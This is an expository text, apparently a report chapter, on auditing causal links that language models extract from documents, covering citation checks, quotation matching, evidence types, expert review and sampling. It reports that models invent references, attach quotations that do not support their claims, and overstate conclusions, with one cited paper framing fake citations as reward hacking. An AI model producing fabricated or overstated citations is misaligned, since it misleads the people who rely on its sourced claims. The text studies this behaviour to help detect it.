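A model can produce a consistent set of claims, or a plausible order of events, without anyone checking a source. In a source audit, a person or a program takes one link at a time and looks for the text it is based on. The table shows the steps for "reduced water → dispersal", the earlier example from Solanki and colleagues' paper.

| Step | Question | Result for this link |
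|---|---|---|
| Passage | Do the quoted words appear in a real document? | Yes |
| Direction | Which is the cause and which the effect? | Water affects people, as in the link |
| Polarity | Does the cause raise or lower the effect, or have none? | Less water, more dispersal, as in the link |
| Hedging | How sure are the authors? | "May have led to"; the link has lost the "may" |
| Scope | Where, when and under what conditions? | The Indus cities, alongside social and economic pressures; the link has lost this |
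| Evidence | What kind of study or testimony is it? | Climate records and simulations for the water, interpretation for the dispersal |
| Origin | Where did the claim start? | The paper's own simulations for the water; for the dispersal, an auditor has to follow the references |

The link doesn't match the source's hedging or scope. A faithful version would be "long river droughts may have contributed to dispersal from the Indus cities", with a note that the last step is interpretation. Programs do the first step in the table well but become less reliable at later steps.

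### Whether the source and the quotation exist

Language models often invent references. In *GhostCite* (2026), half of the 331,809 references they wrote matched no real publication. The references they give for causal claims are also unreliable. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), only 11 to 58 per cent of the papers cited for medical causal hypotheses were valid, depending on the model.

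However, a failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) classifies 22 per cent of 40,840 model-written references as real, 43 per cent as fabricated and 35 per cent as unverifiable. The unverifiable group includes court rulings, because academic indexes don't cover American case law, so a ruling missing from them may well be real. An excavation report from the 1930s or a parish flood register may well be real too, even if a search doesn't find it.

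False alarms are a bigger problem when fabrications are rare. The GhostCite researchers checked 400 rejected references by hand and found that 8 were not fabricated, which implies that their checker rejects about 2 per cent of genuine references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) estimates that 0.14 per cent of the references in 50 published surveys of language-model research are fabricated. Its first version put the figure at 17 per cent because of errors in extracting and classifying the references. At the 0.14 per cent rate, the GhostCite checker would reject at most 14 fabricated references and about 200 genuine ones in every 10,000, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

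Extraction from a given document avoids most of this, because the auditor already has the document and only needs to check the quotation. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, describe a system that instructs the model to quote the text for every arrow it draws. They expect the quotations to reduce invented links. But they compared the finished graph's behaviour with that of a graph drawn by a person, which doesn't show whether each quotation supports its arrow.

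A short program can check whether a quotation appears in the document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Eleven of the models attached a genuine quotation to at least 90 per cent of their claims. Smaller models did much worse, and only 69 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations were genuine.

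The matching of quotes to the source text shouldn't be too strict. While building *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, researchers found that a model often joined two separate extracts from the same statute, as lawyers also do. A plain text search would have classed the result as fabricated, so the researchers accepted joined extracts if every piece appeared in the statute.

That allowance is risky for causal claims. The sentence "Drought, according to an older theory, emptied the cities" contains both "Drought" and "emptied the cities", so a quotation that joins them would pass even though it drops the attribution to an older theory. Having a person read every joined quotation in context is safer.

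### Whether the passage asserts the link

A genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0 per cent of its claims in the guideline test, but they fully supported only 37.1 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3 and 75.6 per cent. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quoted recommendation for aspirin did not specify a week.

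When a quotation did not support its link, the support was usually elsewhere in the guideline. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, and the share of links with support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. An auditor should therefore search the document again before deleting such a link.

Across all 14 models, 3,145 claims had incomplete support. Of these, 2,725 included a detail missing from the quotation, 293 strengthened the wording and 115 widened the scope. Only 12 turned an association into a cause, but clinical guidelines consist largely of recommendations, so they contain few associations to misread. Another model made these judgments, and it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 (kappas of 0.81 and 0.86).

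Models are much better at noticing that a citation is wrong than at identifying the type of error. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,453 pairs of a citing sentence and a source passage. Researchers had created most of the errors by distorting correct citations. Every model had an F1 of at least 0.89 for separating correct citations from wrong ones. When the models also had to name the type of error, the average F1 was 0.54, even with step-by-step reasoning. F1 ranged from 0.28 to 0.53 for overgeneralization and from 0.19 to 0.43 for partly supported claims.

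The first score is high partly because many of the errors were easy to spot. In 431 of the 949 wrong citations, the passage contained nothing to support the claim, and models almost always caught these. An auditor also needs to know the type of error. If a link leaves out a condition from its source, someone can restore it, but a link that cites an unrelated passage has no support.

Simple word lists can do part of this work. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, used them to find four features in sentences that other researchers had already labelled:

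| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Conditions, such as "if" | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedging | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution to someone else | 0.91 | 0.49 |

English has only a few common ways to say "not", so a list can cover nearly all of them, but no list covers every way to express doubt or credit a claim to somebody else. On a smaller sample, using a language model to look for these cues raised recall by 17 points for hedging and 15 for attribution. A program can flag a link if the passage contains "may" and the link contains nothing similar.

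These scores measure only whether a program finds the cue in a given sentence. The program also has to match the link to the right sentence, and many denials contain no negation word.

None of these three studies has a separate category for reversed links. That is a serious gap for causal claims, because "trade depended on the river" and "the river depended on trade" contain the same words. Reducing claims and evidence to triples before comparing them brings other problems. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a reasoning program that does this, with an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.67 for a language model. The program couldn't reject the claim that 5G causes infertility using evidence that non-ionizing radiation does not, because it had no information that 5G is non-ionizing radiation.

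A link can match its quotation and still misrepresent the document if an important qualification appears elsewhere in it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) looked for this problem in reports by seven systems that search for documents and write cited summaries. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and contrary evidence. A third then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence.

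Every system materially overstated at least a fifth of its conclusions on every set of questions. Gemini Deep Research did so for 85 to 93 per cent of its conclusions. Yes-or-no checks produce much better results. One evaluation summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the cited page supported the claim for 78 per cent of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94 per cent of those from Claude with search. The systems and questions differed, which may explain some of the gap, but a yes-or-no check can also pass a claim that one passage supports and another limits.

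The systems overstate conclusions partly because they rarely read what they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 per cent of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, relying on search snippets for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet. A human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's warnings, so a warning is mainly a reason to reread the document. An auditor can also match claims to evidence by searching each document twice, once for passages that support the link and once for passages that limit it.

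### What kind of evidence lies behind the claim

Even a perfect match between a link and its passage doesn't show what evidence the author had for the claim. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation and passage to the reliability of the source. The largest attempt to record the evidence behind each link is in economics, where Garg and Fetzer built a claim graph for each of 44,852 working papers from 1980 to 2023 (*Causal Claims in Economics*, 2026).

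GPT-4o-mini read the first 30 pages of each paper and wrote a structured summary. It did this three times, then extracted a list of links from each summary three times, giving nine lists per paper. Garg and Fetzer kept a link if it appeared in at least four lists. Since each summary produced only three lists, every link they kept came from at least two summaries. This rule removes errors that occur in only one summary, but not errors the model makes every time.

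Each link also has a label for the method behind it. Garg and Fetzer call a link causal only if it rests on one of five designs:

- a randomised experiment
- difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places that a policy affected with changes in places it didn't
- instrumental variables, which use something that shifts the cause and affects the outcome in no other way
- regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off
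- synthetic control, which builds a comparison case from a weighted mix of unaffected ones

For example, one paper reports a randomised trial of small loans in Hyderabad, so its link from microfinance to new businesses counts as causal. Another paper links residential segregation, school quality and family stability to children's chances of moving up the income ladder, but these links rest on correlations, so they don't count as causal. In an ordinary graph, the arrows from both papers would look the same.

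Garg and Fetzer checked the method labels against the 285 papers they could match in a hand-coded collection. Precision and recall were 0.74 and 0.68 for difference-in-differences, 0.73 and 0.75 for regression discontinuity, and 0.93 and 0.53 for instrumental variables. This tests whether the model recognised a method somewhere in the paper, but not whether it attached the method to the right link.

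The label for experiments had a precision of only 0.01 to 0.03 in single runs, because the model flagged between 60 and 70 papers while the hand-coded collection listed only about two as experiments. The collection may also have missed some experiments, since at least 14 per cent of the matched papers, or about 40, had none of the other three labels. Readers are likely to find the experiment label the most convincing, but it would be unwise to trust it until someone resolves this discrepancy.

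Another check compared the links with a second list that the same model extracted from quoted snippets alone. As Garg and Fetzer required links to recur in more runs, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.94 and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.42. They acknowledge that this is a check of self-consistency. It also didn't test the four-in-nine rule.

They also compared the extracted causes and effects with an expert-made list covering 491 of the papers. Average text similarity was 0.17 for causes and 0.14 for effects, where 1 means identical. Randomly paired papers scored below 0.01, so the model was clearly finding the right subject. These scores can't show that it found the right link.

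To compare papers, the system merges variables by assigning each one a standard economics subject code, which added more errors. In the paper on income mobility, it gave "parent income" and "income inequality" the same code. In a paper on Indian trade, it put "imported intermediates" under Y20, the code for introductory material. An auditor should therefore compare the source with the original wording of the link and ignore the code.

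The average share of links resting on one of the five designs rose from 7.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.7 per cent in 2020. The early figures may be too high, since the model labelled 10.5 per cent of papers from 1980 as using difference-in-differences, when few economists used it. Even in 2020, about two-thirds of the links in an average paper rested on something else, such as theory, simulation or correlation, so most of the arrows in such a graph are not tested effects. Those links aren't necessarily false. The case that smoking causes lung cancer relied heavily on observational studies.

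These labels would be of little use in archaeology, where almost every link would be classed as "non-causal". A more useful scheme would separate measurements, simulations, eyewitness reports and later interpretation. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Structure Discovery from Fragmented Textual Knowledge (CausalMosaic)*, a project plan from the Technical University of Munich, proposes weighting each link by the quality of the study behind it and ignoring the model's own confidence. It borrows from GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. The plan doesn't yet report results.

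### Links that lead back to a headline

The Reddit graph by Hagen and colleagues covers all of science but records less about each link. Their program extracted 198,641 claims and counterclaims from 807,335 titles posted to the r/science forum, and it stored a pointer from each claim or counterclaim to its source title. About 4 per cent are counterclaims.

Keeping both claims and denials makes disagreements easy to find. The Reddit graph contains 143 pairs of events for which one title asserts a causal link and another denies it. It can reveal conflicts such as the one between the titles "Exercise Can Prevent Depression" and "Exercise 'no help for depression'". Two older graphs, CauseNet and Cause Effect Graph, contain the claim that vaccines cause autism, but their builders typically filtered out denials. The Reddit graph includes a counterclaim, which a reader can trace to the post it came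 from.

The program's accuracy on the forum is less certain because its F1 scores come from other collections of labelled sentences. On those collections, its step for marking causes and effects had a precision of only 65 to 68 per cent, measured by how far the marked text overlapped with the human labels. The released graph also uses a rewriting step that changes 23 per cent of the descriptions. This step scored 0.57 for faithfulness, higher than the language model's rewrites but lower than the original wording.

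The program took the title "Ultraslow earthquake indicates deep crustal movement" to mean that the earthquake caused the movement, although the earthquake is only a sign of it. This error would be especially harmful in archaeology, because archaeologists constantly reason from traces to causes. Such a program could read "the ash layer indicates a fire" as a claim that the ash caused the fire.

The graph doesn't record hedging, so "may cause" and "causes" produce the same link. The titles average only 13 words, and their writers have often already left out the conditions on a claim. An auditor who stops at the title has shown only that someone on Reddit posted the claim. The auditor then needs to open the article behind the post and the study behind the article, comparing the wording each time.

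### When the source itself overstates

Suppose a survey finds that people who skip breakfast weigh more, and its authors conclude that skipping breakfast increases weight. A perfect extractor returns "skipping breakfast → higher weight". The link has full source support, but the survey can't establish it, because busy people may both skip breakfast and exercise less. Weakening the claim to an association would bring it closer to the evidence but misreport what the authors wrote. It is better to record the claim's wording and the study design separately.

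Causal wording of this kind is common. In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) ran a trained classifier on the conclusions of 81,132 medical abstracts from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment. The classifier found a causal claim in 31.0 per cent of the conclusions, not counting hedged statements such as "may increase". Its macro-averaged F1 was 0.89. Wang and Yu had removed 23,376 papers whose conclusions contained neither a causal nor a correlational claim. With those included, the share would be about 24 per cent.

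Neither figure is an error rate, because Wang and Yu didn't judge whether each claim was justified, and some researchers argue that careful methods can support causal conclusions from observational data. But less experienced authors and smaller teams used causal language more often, even after adjustment for study design, journal and topic. An extraction system that treats confident wording as a sign of strong evidence would therefore partly be measuring authors' habits.

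*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) comes closer to an error rate. It compares the wording of 185 claims about the inner workings of AI models with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5 per cent could imply a stronger causal conclusion than the method supported. A typical example is writing that a model "encodes" something when the researchers have shown only that they can predict it from the model's internal state. The rate was the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so reading the full text wouldn't have avoided the problem.

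Authors also misreport each other. A 2015 review of medical journals, which Liu and colleagues summarise, found errors in about 25 per cent of statements that cited another work, and major errors in 11.9 per cent. If that rate applied independently at every step, a claim passed along through three citations would avoid major errors with probability

0.881³ ≈ 0.68

An auditor who checks only the last paper in such a chain would miss anything that went wrong earlier.

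### Five articles and one press release

Suppose five news articles report that blocked drains caused a flood. Before reading them, an engineer gives the link a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a reporter who investigates would blame the drains with probability 0.6 if they were the cause and 0.2 if they weren't. One such article multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3:

odds after one article = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 0.25

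If all five reporters investigated independently, the odds would be multiplied by 3 five times:

odds after five independent articles = 1/9 × 3⁵ = 27, a probability of 0.96

Now suppose that one official investigated and wrote a press release, and that all five newspapers copied it. Once the press release exists, the newspapers print it whether or not it is right. If the official is as reliable as one of the reporters, the press release multiplies the odds by 3 and each copy multiplies them by 1:

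odds after five copies = 1/9 × 3 × 1⁵ = 1/3, a probability of 0.25

The five articles count once, and a hundred more copies wouldn't change the result.

Real cases often fall in between. For example, each newspaper might make a quick phone call first, and print the story with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.80 if it is false. Each article multiplies the odds that the story is true by about 1.19, and all five together raise its probability from 0.25 to about 0.44. If newspapers preferred surprising stories and false ones were more surprising, the multiplier could fall below 1.

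Shared wording, figures or mistakes are good signs of copying. Garg and Fetzer found 2,520 titles that appeared in both of their paper collections in the same year, and merged them so that each paper counted once. Their nine passes over each paper are also just one source. Hagen and colleagues removed 49,699 duplicate Reddit titles, but two differently worded titles about the same study would both remain.

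Sources can also depend on each other without copying. If two papers analyse the same sediment core, a mistake in dating the core affects both.

Citation counts can mislead even more. Liu and colleagues describe how a fault in the system that resolves article identifiers caused thousands of unrelated papers to cite a short paper on how male moths choose a mate. One of those papers cites it for the use of organic materials in electronics.

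In another of their cases, researchers counted how many focus groups earlier studies had used. The number ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5, and the researchers didn't recommend a number. They later examined 205 articles that cited their work and found that 50.7 per cent had presented the descriptive figures as advice. One article justified its three focus groups as "a number recommended in recently published studies". False causal claims can spread in the same way, although this claim isn't causal. A program that counted citations would count about 104 articles as support for a recommendation the researchers never made.

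## Expert review and tests on cases with known answers

Experts can catch some mistakes that checking a claim against its source would miss. A hydrologist may know that boats could never have used a certain stretch of river, even if five sources describe trade along it. But an expert on the Indus decline has no second case to study either, and has read many of the books that were probably in the models' training data. An expert's approval of a link is therefore useful only if experts can tell good links from bad ones, which researchers can measure.

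### Approval without agreement

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took causal claims from online arguments about the climate and had nine language models fill in the missing steps between cause and effect. One chain linked climate change to the risk of species extinction through ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, disrupted food webs and the collapse of fish populations.

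Ten master's and PhD students from a communication faculty then reviewed 36 chains by OpenAI's o1, with four students judging each chain. They didn't know that a model had written them. By majority vote, they accepted 27 of the 36 as causal at every step and 24 as logically coherent. However, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was only 0.084 for the first question and 0.035 for the second. The formula is

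kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where observed agreement is how often two reviewers give the same answer about the same chain. Suppose that 75 per cent of all the individual answers were "yes". Two reviewers who answered at random in that proportion would agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A kappa of 0.084 means that real pairs agreed about 66 per cent of the time, which is hardly better.

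The majority vote hides this. If four people say "yes" at random three times out of four, the chance that at least three of them accept a chain is

0.75⁴ + 4 × 0.75³ × 0.25 ≈ 0.74

and 74 per cent of 36 is about 27. People who had never read the chains could have produced the same headline result.

The chains may still have been good. If all 36 were sound and the students made occasional random slips, kappa would also be close to zero. What the low kappa does rule out is using the vote to choose which chains to keep, because the students didn't consistently prefer some chains to others. More reviewers would help only slowly. Treating kappa as the correlation between two reviewers' answers, the reliability of a panel of n people is

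n × kappa / [1 + (n − 1) × kappa]

This gives 0.27 for four students, and reaching 0.8 would take 44. Even then, the result would be repeatable but not necessarily correct, since 44 people can share a mistaken belief.

The models' own verdicts were no better as a guide. For each original claim, the sample included the chain that models most agreed was sound and the one they most agreed was broken. The students and the models disagreed on about half the chains, as they would if their verdicts were unrelated, partly because the models' test was very strict. A chain failed if a model answered that any one of its steps could also run backwards, and models gave that answer for about half of all reversed steps. All four students accepted the chain about shell-forming organisms, while nearly all the models rejected it. But two of the students also accepted a chain that went from "rich countries"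 through fossil fuels and an enhanced greenhouse effect back to "rich countries", and then on to climate change.

Allein and colleagues describe the students as argumentation experts. They weren't climate scientists, who might have agreed more.

### Clinicians reviewing therapy graphs

Reviewers trained in the subject did not agree much more in a study of psychotherapy. In *InsightFlow*, Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3 8B, a small open model, to draw a graph of each patient's problems and their causes from transcripts of 46 intake sessions. Two trained annotators also drew a graph for each session.

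Gupta and colleagues compared the graphs using NetSimile, which scores structural similarity from 0 to 1. The annotators' graphs scored 0.45 against each other on average, and the model's scored 0.38 and 0.43 against theirs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model falls within the natural variation between clinicians, but this is true for only half of the sessions. In that half, the annotators' graphs scored 0.37 against each other, and the model's scored 0.40 and 0.46 against theirs. In the other half, which had different annotators, the annotators' graphs scored 0.53 and the model's only 0.36 and 0.40. NetSimile also ignores the labels on the boxes, so graphs about unrelated subjects could score as very similar.

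Clinical reviewers rated the model's graphs at about 3.2 to 3.4 out of 5 on average, where 3 means acceptable but in need of some refinement. Agreement between the reviewers was close to chance, with Fleiss' kappas from about −0.02 to 0.07. Fleiss' kappa can understate agreement on a scale like this, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Even so, the average rating is a poor guide to how another clinician would judge a particular graph. The paper also gives the number of raters as five in its methods and three in its results.

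The model's graphs had more direct links that bypassed an intermediate cause than the annotators' graphs did. If noise disturbs a patient's sleep and poor sleep causes fatigue, a clinician would typically draw noise → poor sleep → fatigue, while the model often added noise → fatigue. Its graphs averaged 1.06 such triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two sets of human graphs. Gupta and colleagues attribute the extra links to the method, which asked the model about every pair of factors separately, and report that reviewers generally found them plausible.

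A reviewer who considers only plausibility has no reason to object to these indirect links, even in a graph meant to show only direct causes. It would be better to ask whether the noise would still tire a patient who slept well.

### Asking experts without leading them

Researchers who lack data have long used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probabilities or causal links from experts. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) lists the usual steps: define the questions, write a protocol, train the experts in expressing probabilities, interview them, give feedback and analyse the answers. In the Delphi method, experts first answer alone and anonymously, then see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. They answer alone first because the other experts' opinions can't be counted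 as separate evidence once a senior archaeologist has told them that drought emptied the cities.

For the same reason, reviewers should write down their own links before they see the model's. *ClimateCause* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) used both independent labelling and review to identify causal relations in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Two annotators first labelled 11 statements separately. They agreed perfectly on which statements contained a causal claim, but their agreement on the words that signalled it was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.075), and each often found relations that the other had missed. For the other 64 statements, one annotator labelled the relations and the other reviewed the labels. The reviewer changed nothing in 43 of these statements, and most of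 the changes to the rest concerned wording.

Some of that improvement was probably real, because the researchers had clarified the guidelines between the two rounds. The annotators had also tended to accept each other's relations after discussing them. But an accepted relation may be correct, or the reviewer may just have found no reason to object. The second procedure alone would not have shown how differently two careful people read the same sentence.

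Showing reviewers a proposed answer is common because it saves time. For *Urinary tract infections in children*, a core team drew an initial causal framework, and a wider group of clinicians confirmed, corrected or expanded it. The team decided that a full Delphi process wasn't necessary because many of the relationships were uncontroversial. That is reasonable for visible events in a clear sequence, but not for a question such as why a civilisation fell. Shaposhnyk and colleagues did something similar with two models. One generated 12 links about sleep and health, and the other, whose prompt attributed them to "another expert", confirmed 10.

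The form of a question can also lead reviewers. "Does drought cause migration?" suggests both a link and a direction. A prompt in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) uses a scale from −10 to 10, with positive numbers if A comes before B in the causal order, negative numbers if B comes before A, and 0 for no clear order. The prompt was written for language models but would suit people just as well. Experts may also need to give probabilities separately from the causal links. Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, found that a model's probabilities still differed from experts', and that some of the errors spread through the network when they tested the network on climate scenarios.

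Agreement is much better when the reviewers have a definite answer to find. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) generated short patient descriptions from graphs with known links. Two people and two models then tried to recover the directed links from 150 descriptions without seeing the graphs. The agreement score was 0.631 between the two people and averaged 0.673 between a person and a model. These readers were judging what links a text conveyed, and the texts had been written to convey particular links. A historian is therefore likely to be more reliable about whether a passage asserts a link than about whether the link is true.

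### Planted links

A high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how reviewers treat bad links. In *C²DLM* (2025), two people with science or engineering degrees checked 311 model-generated links, judging whether the listed causes could logically account for each effect. Their accuracy scores for the links were 94.8 and 92.0 per cent. Scores this high could mean that the links were good or that almost any link would pass this test.

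To find out, an organiser can mix in links whose status is already known. For source support, false ones are easy to make by reversing a real link or attaching it to a passage about something else. The organiser also needs some planted links that the text clearly supports. Then

share really supported = (share approved − share of false links approved) / (share of supported links approved − share of false links approved)

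Suppose reviewers approve 85 per cent of a model's links and 95 per cent of the planted supported links. If they approve 20 per cent of the planted false links, the estimated share of the model's links that are supported is 0.65 / 0.75, or about 87 per cent. If they approve 60 per cent of the planted false links, the estimate falls to 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71 per cent. If they approve false and supported links equally often, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, because their approval does not distinguish supported links from false ones.

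Neither the climate chain study nor *InsightFlow* planted false links. The closest test with experts is in *Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions based on published economics that the researchers revised in 2026 and renamed *EconCausal*. Three economists, given a finding from a related study, predicted whether one thing would increase another, decrease it, have no effect or have mixed effects. When the finding was genuine, they got 21 of 30 answers right. On a separate set of questions, where the researchers had changed the direction of the finding, they got 7 of 30 right, about what guessing would produce. Commercial models averaged 50 per cent on those questions.

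Thirty answers is a very small sample, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Being misled by false evidence is also different from approving a false causal link. But the result is a good reason not to assume that expertise protects a reviewer from being misled by a confident wrong answer.

Cooke's method, another form of expert elicitation, asks experts questions whose answers the organisers know, then gives more weight to the experts who do well. For an archaeological panel, those questions could concern links that later excavation or dating has settled. Without a check against known answers, a panel can approve a method that makes many mistakes. In *Enhancing Causal Discovery in Chronic Diseases*, three clinicians and three statisticians judged a model-based method clinically plausible and robust after five rounds of review. Against a reference graph, its precision for directed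 arrows was 0.735 and its recall was 0.500, so about a quarter of its arrows were wrong and half of the correct ones were missing.

### Carrying over an error rate

Researchers can also use reference graphs like that one to estimate a model's error rate. They run the same model, with the same prompt, on documents with known answers, count the mistakes, and assume a similar error rate on documents where nobody knows the answers. Jeong and colleagues ran this type of test with official hurricane reports.

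Two studies of very different texts report similar figures for how often the source supports an extracted claim. To build the benchmark *EconCausal*, Lee and colleagues used language models to extract causal findings from economics and finance papers. Three economics professors, two of them co-authors, checked 206 findings and approved 83.5 per cent. Almost none had the wrong direction. The most common fault was that the finding wasn't one of the paper's main claims, which matters for a benchmark but doesn't mean the paper fails to support it.

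Lee and colleagues also had three other models filter the findings, but this helped surprisingly little. The filter removed 13 of the 34 findings that the professors had rejected and 36 of the 172 they had approved (counts calculated from the reported percentages). Approval rose only from 83.5 per cent of all findings to 86.6 per cent of those that remained.

Causal Map (2025), a company that makes software for analysing interviews, tested GPT-4 on interviews about an agriculture and nutrition programme. Of the 180 links GPT-4 extracted, 84 per cent got full marks for naming the right cause and effect, reporting a real claim instead of a hypothetical one, and getting the direction of causation right. When GPT-4 had a partial list of standard labels to work from, 87 per cent of its 172 links got full marks. The company warns that the sample was small and relatively easy and that the rating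 was informal.

Whether a causal link is true is much harder to test this way. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* compared models' links with a database of 1,560 "scientifically validated" causal pairs from IPCC reports. In the largest test, 95 per cent of the links that could be checked were correct.

That figure covers only 545 of the 76,812 links the models produced, or 0.7 per cent, because the rest could not be checked against the database. In a smaller test, 21 of 3,734 links could be checked, and only 11 of those were correct. The links that can be checked are also likely to be the familiar ones, since both their cause and their effect have to resemble phrases in the IPCC reports.

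A more serious problem is that the test counts a link as wrong only if the database contains the same link in reverse. If a model links two unrelated events, the database has no path between them in either direction, so the link is excluded as unverifiable. The 95 per cent therefore measures how often models get the direction right when two events are connected. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, only 1.5 per cent of the false links were reversed.

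The database itself contains inferences. Annotators extracted 653 pairs from the reports, and the researchers obtained the other 907 by following chains of arrows. Some of these 907 may be false, as with any joined links, and the IPCC hasn't necessarily endorsed them. Allein and colleagues note that, even for the extracted pairs, the confidence level of an IPCC statement may not apply to every causal relation in it.

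### When the error rate does not carry over

A test can understate a model's error rate if the answers were in its training data, which is the reason for familiarity audits. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* recommends building tests from research published after a model's training. Lee and colleagues did this with 101 questions based on papers from after August 2025. The average score of 12 commercial models fell from 77.9 to 73.2 per cent, while the average of seven open models rose by a point. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 21 points. The newer questions covered different papers, so prior exposure to the answers may not explain these changes. But the changes varied enough between models that an average over many models is a poor guide to the one somebody plans to use.

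Texts also differ in difficulty. An economics abstract usually states its main finding in one sentence, whereas an excavation report may spread a tentative argument over thirty pages. Anuyah and colleagues found that models rarely omitted a claim's conditions when extracting it from artificial paragraphs but often omitted them with real papers.

The same error rates give lower precision when genuine links are rarer, as the Hepar2 graph showed. Suppose an extractor reports 90 per cent of the candidate links that a text asserts and 10 per cent of those it doesn't. Its precision would be 0.90 on economics abstracts that assert half of the candidate links, but only 0.50 on medieval chronicles that assert one in ten.

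The error rates to apply to new texts are therefore the 90 and 10 per cent, combined with an estimate of how common genuine links are in those texts. A single score can be very misleading, as in the first version of Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where the correct answer to all 10,012 of the simplest questions was "true". A program that always answered "true" would have scored 100 per cent on those questions, while GPT-5 scored 29 per cent.

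A model can also be less reliable on some kinds of claim than it is on average. On finance papers that reported no effect, GPT-4o's stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 84 percentage points. A historian interested mainly in claims that drought did *not* cause something can't rely on an error rate that comes mostly from positive findings.

A well-established causal link may not hold in another setting. Lee and colleagues matched 415 pairs of comparable findings from different economic settings, and the effect differed in 124 of them, including 50 in which it was reversed. These counts may overstate how often effects vary, because one paper in each pair cited the other, and contradictory results may attract citations. On the 124 pairs, nineteen models were right 56 per cent of the time when they saw only the new setting, and 44 per cent when they also saw the finding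 from the other setting. Similarly, good evidence that drought drives people out of farming villages today could mislead a model or a historian about the Indus cities.

### Checking a random sample

For source support, there is no need to borrow an error rate from another field, because reviewers can check a random sample of the links in the graph itself. Suppose they check 100 and find that the cited passages support 85. With p = 0.85, n = 100 and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95 per cent interval (the Wilson interval) gives

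[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.869 ± 0.073) / 1.038

≈ 0.77 to 0.91

In a graph of 2,000 links, about 1,530 to 1,810 would have support. Checking 400 links and finding the same share would narrow the interval to 81–88 per cent.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers pick the links that interest them, or the ones with the clearest quotations, the formula doesn't apply. It also assumes that the links are independent, but links from one document often share a fault, such as a model misunderstanding who is speaking. Suppose the 100 links come from ten documents, ten from each, and the correlation between results within a document is 0.2. The sample is then worth only

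100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36 independent links

and the interval widens to between 70 and 93 per cent. Causal Map's 180 links came from just three sources, so its figure of 84 per cent is less certain than the number of links suggests. It is better to take a few links from each of many documents than many links from a few.

Any mistakes by the reviewers add further uncertainty, which planted links can help to estimate. The sample also can't show how many links the model missed. To find out, someone has to choose passages at random, extract their links without seeing the model's, and compare the two lists.

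The interval of 77 to 91 per cent is for the share of links that the sources support, and the share that are true could fall outside it.

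## Weighing evidence about a single past event

A random sample can show that sources support about 85 per cent of the links in a graph, but not whether drought helped to empty the Indus cities. To test a claim like that, historians and political scientists work out what traces each rival explanation would lead them to expect in letters, ruins or sediments from that one case, and then compare them with what is there. Political scientists call this process tracing. *Process Tracing and Narrative Science* finds similar reasoning in how scholars use narrative to explain particular events.

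### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, described the best-known tests in 1997. A true explanation must pass a hoop test, although false ones often pass it too. For example, if drought emptied the Indus cities, there must have been a drought. A false explanation would rarely pass a smoking-gun test, although a true one may fail it. An inscription recording that a town was moving because its wells had failed would be a smoking gun, but nobody has yet deciphered the Indus script. Van Evera called a test a straw in the wind if passing or failing it is only weak evidence, and doubly decisive if either result is strong evidence.

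All four are matters of degree. We can express each as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

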